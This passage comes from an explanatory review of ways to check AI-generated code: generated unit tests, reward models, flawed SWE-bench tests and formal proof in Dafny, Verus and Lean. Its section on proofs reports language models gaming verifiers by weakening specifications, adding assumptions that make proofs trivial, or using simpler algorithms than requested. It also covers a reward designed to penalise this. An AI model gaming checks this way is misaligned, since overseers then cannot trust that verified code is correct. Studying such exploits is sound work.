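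CodeRM selects programs nearly as well as CVeDRL even though two thirds of its tests are bad. Many of the bad tests probably don't affect the ranking because every program fails them, including the correct ones. A bad test does harm when its mistake matches a mistake in the programs. For example, if a test with four orders from three customers expects the answer 4, the function that counts orders passes and the correct one fails.

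Shi and colleagues also derive a condition under which choosing by tests is reliable. If *c* is the average branch coverage, *N* the number of programs and *M* the number of independent sets of tests, the probability *p* that a test is right must satisfy

*p* ≥ (1 + √((2/*M*) ln(*N*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q′*)))) / (1 + *c*)

*q* is the chance that a random program is right, and *q′* is the chance of choosing a right one. With full coverage and a very large number of tests, *p* only has to exceed one half. With 100 programs, 100 tests, *q* = 0.5 and *q′* = 0.9, *p* has to be at least 0.68. With ten tests, *p* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, yet CVeDRL's accuracy levels off at about ten tests. CodeRM's tests on HumanEval+ are right only a third of the time, so they don't meet the condition either. The condition is therefore far too strict to predict when generated tests will work. It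 also assumes that tests are independent, but a model that misreads the task will write many tests with the same mistake.

Shi and colleagues claim that CVeDRL is more than 20 times as fast as CodeRM. That figure is based on tokens per second divided by model size. CVeDRL is 2.7 times as fast when measured by time per step.

### Rewarding tests that tell programs apart

CVeDRL's training never checks whether a test rejects wrong programs. A test that every program passes can earn a full reward if it reaches all the branches. The function that counts customers may have few branches, so tests without a repeat customer could easily reach them all.

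Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, reward a test for separating good programs from bad ones. Their system, CoVer, trains one model to write both programs and tests. It runs 16 programs on the model's own tests and on the benchmark's reference tests. The reward for a generated test is the mutual information between its verdicts and the share of reference tests that each program passes. This measures how much information the verdicts give about the programs' quality.

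Suppose two of four programs pass every reference test and the other two pass none. CoVer gives a test a reward of one bit, the maximum here, if only the good programs pass it, and zero if all four pass. A test that only the bad programs pass would also carry one bit of information, so CoVer rewards a test only when better programs are more likely to pass it.

With this training, a 7B model's first-attempt accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 30.18% to 35.94%. Accuracy was 33.91% when a reward for tests that all correct programs pass replaced the information reward, and 33.51% when the model was trained only to write programs. Learning to write informative tests therefore seems to make the model better at writing programs.

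There is weaker evidence that CoVer's training also makes the model better at checking programs. When the model used CodeT to choose among eight programs, accuracy was 38.97% before training and 42.47% after. Nunez and Najafirad take this 3.5-point gain as a sign of better tests. But training raised single-attempt accuracy by more, 5.8 points. CodeT's selection added 8.8 points for the original model and only 6.5 for the trained one, perhaps because the trained model made fewer mistakes for CodeT to filter out. A better experiment would have both models write tests for the same programs.

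CoVer needs reference tests during training but not afterward. Without them, the same model would write the programs and define what counts as correct, so it could learn to make the same mistake in both.

### Choosing between them

Generated tests may currently be a better choice than reward models for short programs. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) compares the two at ranking solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems. Tests written by the best general models beat the reward models on most measures. Tests written by a 32B Qwen model were about as good as a reward model of similar size at putting the best solution first, but worse at ranking the wrong solutions.

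For agents, the comparison by Shum and colleagues suggests the opposite, at least for the test-based verifiers they tried. A useful test is harder to write for a large project than for a short function because it has to set up the right state and reproduce the bug.

| Check | What it needs in use | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for short programs | The task and the program | One pass through a small model | Small mistakes that change the behaviour |
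| SWE-RM | The full record of an attempt | One pass over a very long text | Attempts unlike its training data |
| Generated tests | A test writer and a sandbox | Writing tests and running every program on them | Tests that repeat a program's mistake |

A system that already runs its programs in a sandbox can add generated tests fairly easily. A reward model makes more sense when running the code is slow or unsafe, or when too many programs get the same test score.

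### Faulty benchmark tests

All of these results depend on benchmark tests, which have many of the same problems as BIRD's reference queries. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In July it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were broken.

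The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, because problems with unfair tests are more likely to be among those that models fail. But 59.4% of 138 is 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems have flawed tests, even though people reviewed all of them before its release.

Shum and colleagues describe tests that are too specific or unrelated to the issue. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentions. Such tests cause correct changes to be labeled No, and missing tests cause wrong changes to be labeled Yes.

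The errors affect both the training and the evaluation of reward models. SWE-RM's training tasks come largely from automated collections whose tests nobody has checked, so some of its labels must be wrong. Its gain of 38 tasks is smaller than the number of benchmark problems with flawed tests. Most of the gain is probably real, since a reward model can hardly predict what an unrelated test requires, but small differences between verifiers on this benchmark are weak evidence that one is better.

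### Proving a program correct

A program verifier can prove that a program is correct for every input, which no set of tests can do. It needs a specification of what the program must do, written in a formal language. It usually also needs proof annotations, which are intermediate facts that help it complete the proof.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that searches a list for a value *x* and returns a position *i*. The specification has three conditions:

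- *i* is between 0 and the length of the list.
- If *i* is less than the length, the item at position *i* is *x*.
- No item before position *i* is *x*.

The program checks the items one at a time. Its main annotation is a loop invariant, a fact that holds before and after every step. Here, the invariant is that none of the items checked so far is *x*. The program verifier turns the conditions and annotations into logical statements, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. If the solver proves them all, the program meets the specification for every list and every *x*.

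The guarantee is only that the program meets the specification, which may be incomplete or wrong. Without the third condition, a program that always returns the length of the list, meaning "not found", would satisfy the other two, and the program verifier would certify it even though it never finds anything. If a specification defined the number of customers as the number of orders, the verifier would certify the function that counts orders.

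Language models can also exploit the proof system by weakening the specification or adding an assumption that the solver accepts without proof. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing 77 textbook algorithms in three languages and proving them correct. In Dafny, one of the three languages, Gemini 3 Flash produced programs that passed the verifier for 55.8% of the tasks, but this fell to 40.3% after a language model judge rejected some of them. Some of the rejected programs contained assumptions that made the proof trivial, and others met the specification with a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

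The same model reached only 24.7% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 7.8% in Lean, where the model must write more of the proof itself. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 42.9%, 11.7% and 11.7% in the three languages. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

Ma and colleagues trained models with a reward designed to prevent cheating. It gives partial credit for the share of required statements that a program proves, and fixes the list in advance so the model can't make the task easier. A complete proof without cheating scores between 2 and 3, and a partial one between 0 and 1. A program that changes the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less.

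On held-out Dafny tasks, this raised the share of verified programs from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward. On SWE-Proof, which adds formal specifications to the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. Both test sets are probably small, since the percentages are consistent with 62 Dafny programs and as few as 16 SWE-Proof programs.

When the agent also had to repair the real project, its changes passed the project's tests on 72.5% of the held-out tasks, up from 59.6%. The proof covers a separate Python program that models the relevant behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee that the change to the project is correct. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, so some of the failures may come from faulty tests.

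In both studies, people or the benchmark supplied the specification. According to Zhao and colleagues, an outside review found errors in the specifications for 10% of the problems in another benchmark, Verina, even though its developers had tested the specifications. A user who asks for a program in English has no specification, so a model would have to write that as well.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this harder task on 161 problems in Lean. The model first writes a specification, which must match a hidden one, and then a program with a proof that it meets the specification. All the methods tested struggled to complete both parts. In deployment there is no hidden specification, so someone has to read the model's specification and decide whether it matches what the user meant.
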